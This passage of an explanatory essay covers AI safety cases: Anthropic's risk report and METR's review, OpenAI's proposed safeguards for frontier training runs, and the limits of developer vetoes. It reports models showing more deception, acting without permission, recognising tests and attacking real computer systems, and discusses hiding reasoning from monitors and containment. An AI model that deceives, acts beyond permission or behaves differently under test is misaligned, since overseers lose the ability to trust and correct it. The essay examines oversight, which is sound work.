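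Interpretability is most directly relevant to the alignment assessment, because Anthropic's audits have examined internal activity as well as behaviour. The eight main claims do not include a claim that anyone understands how the models work.

Outside reviewers could check little of this independently. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They based their review, which they call "relatively lightweight", only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

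### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

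According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not later use. Developers would clean the training data, measure how often a model recognises tests, and set the levels of recognition that would block the run. They would also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions and attack their own containment systems to find gaps. Programs that score the model would not see its chain of thought, so that training does not teach it to hide its reasoning.

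*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家) reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. However, all these people work for the company, and the veto offers little protection if everyone who holds it wants the run to continue.

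In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the list a good aspiration but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment.

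Developers have mostly held models back because of how they behaved. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and a tendency to act without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic later postponed a training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, after a series of incidents across the industry.

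Interpretability plays a larger part in explaining such incidents. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which circumstances drove its decision. His team has used interpretability to study recent cases in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. In its guidelines, OpenAI also asks developers to find the root cause of misalignment incidents, though a behavioural experiment may sometimes be enough.

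A hospital that wants to use one of these models still has a stated use, such as summarising notes before a clinic, and can write its own safety case for that use. The developer's argument about catastrophic misbehaviour provides little evidence about whether a summary will omit a penicillin allergy. The hospital therefore has to test for such omissions on its own notes, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.
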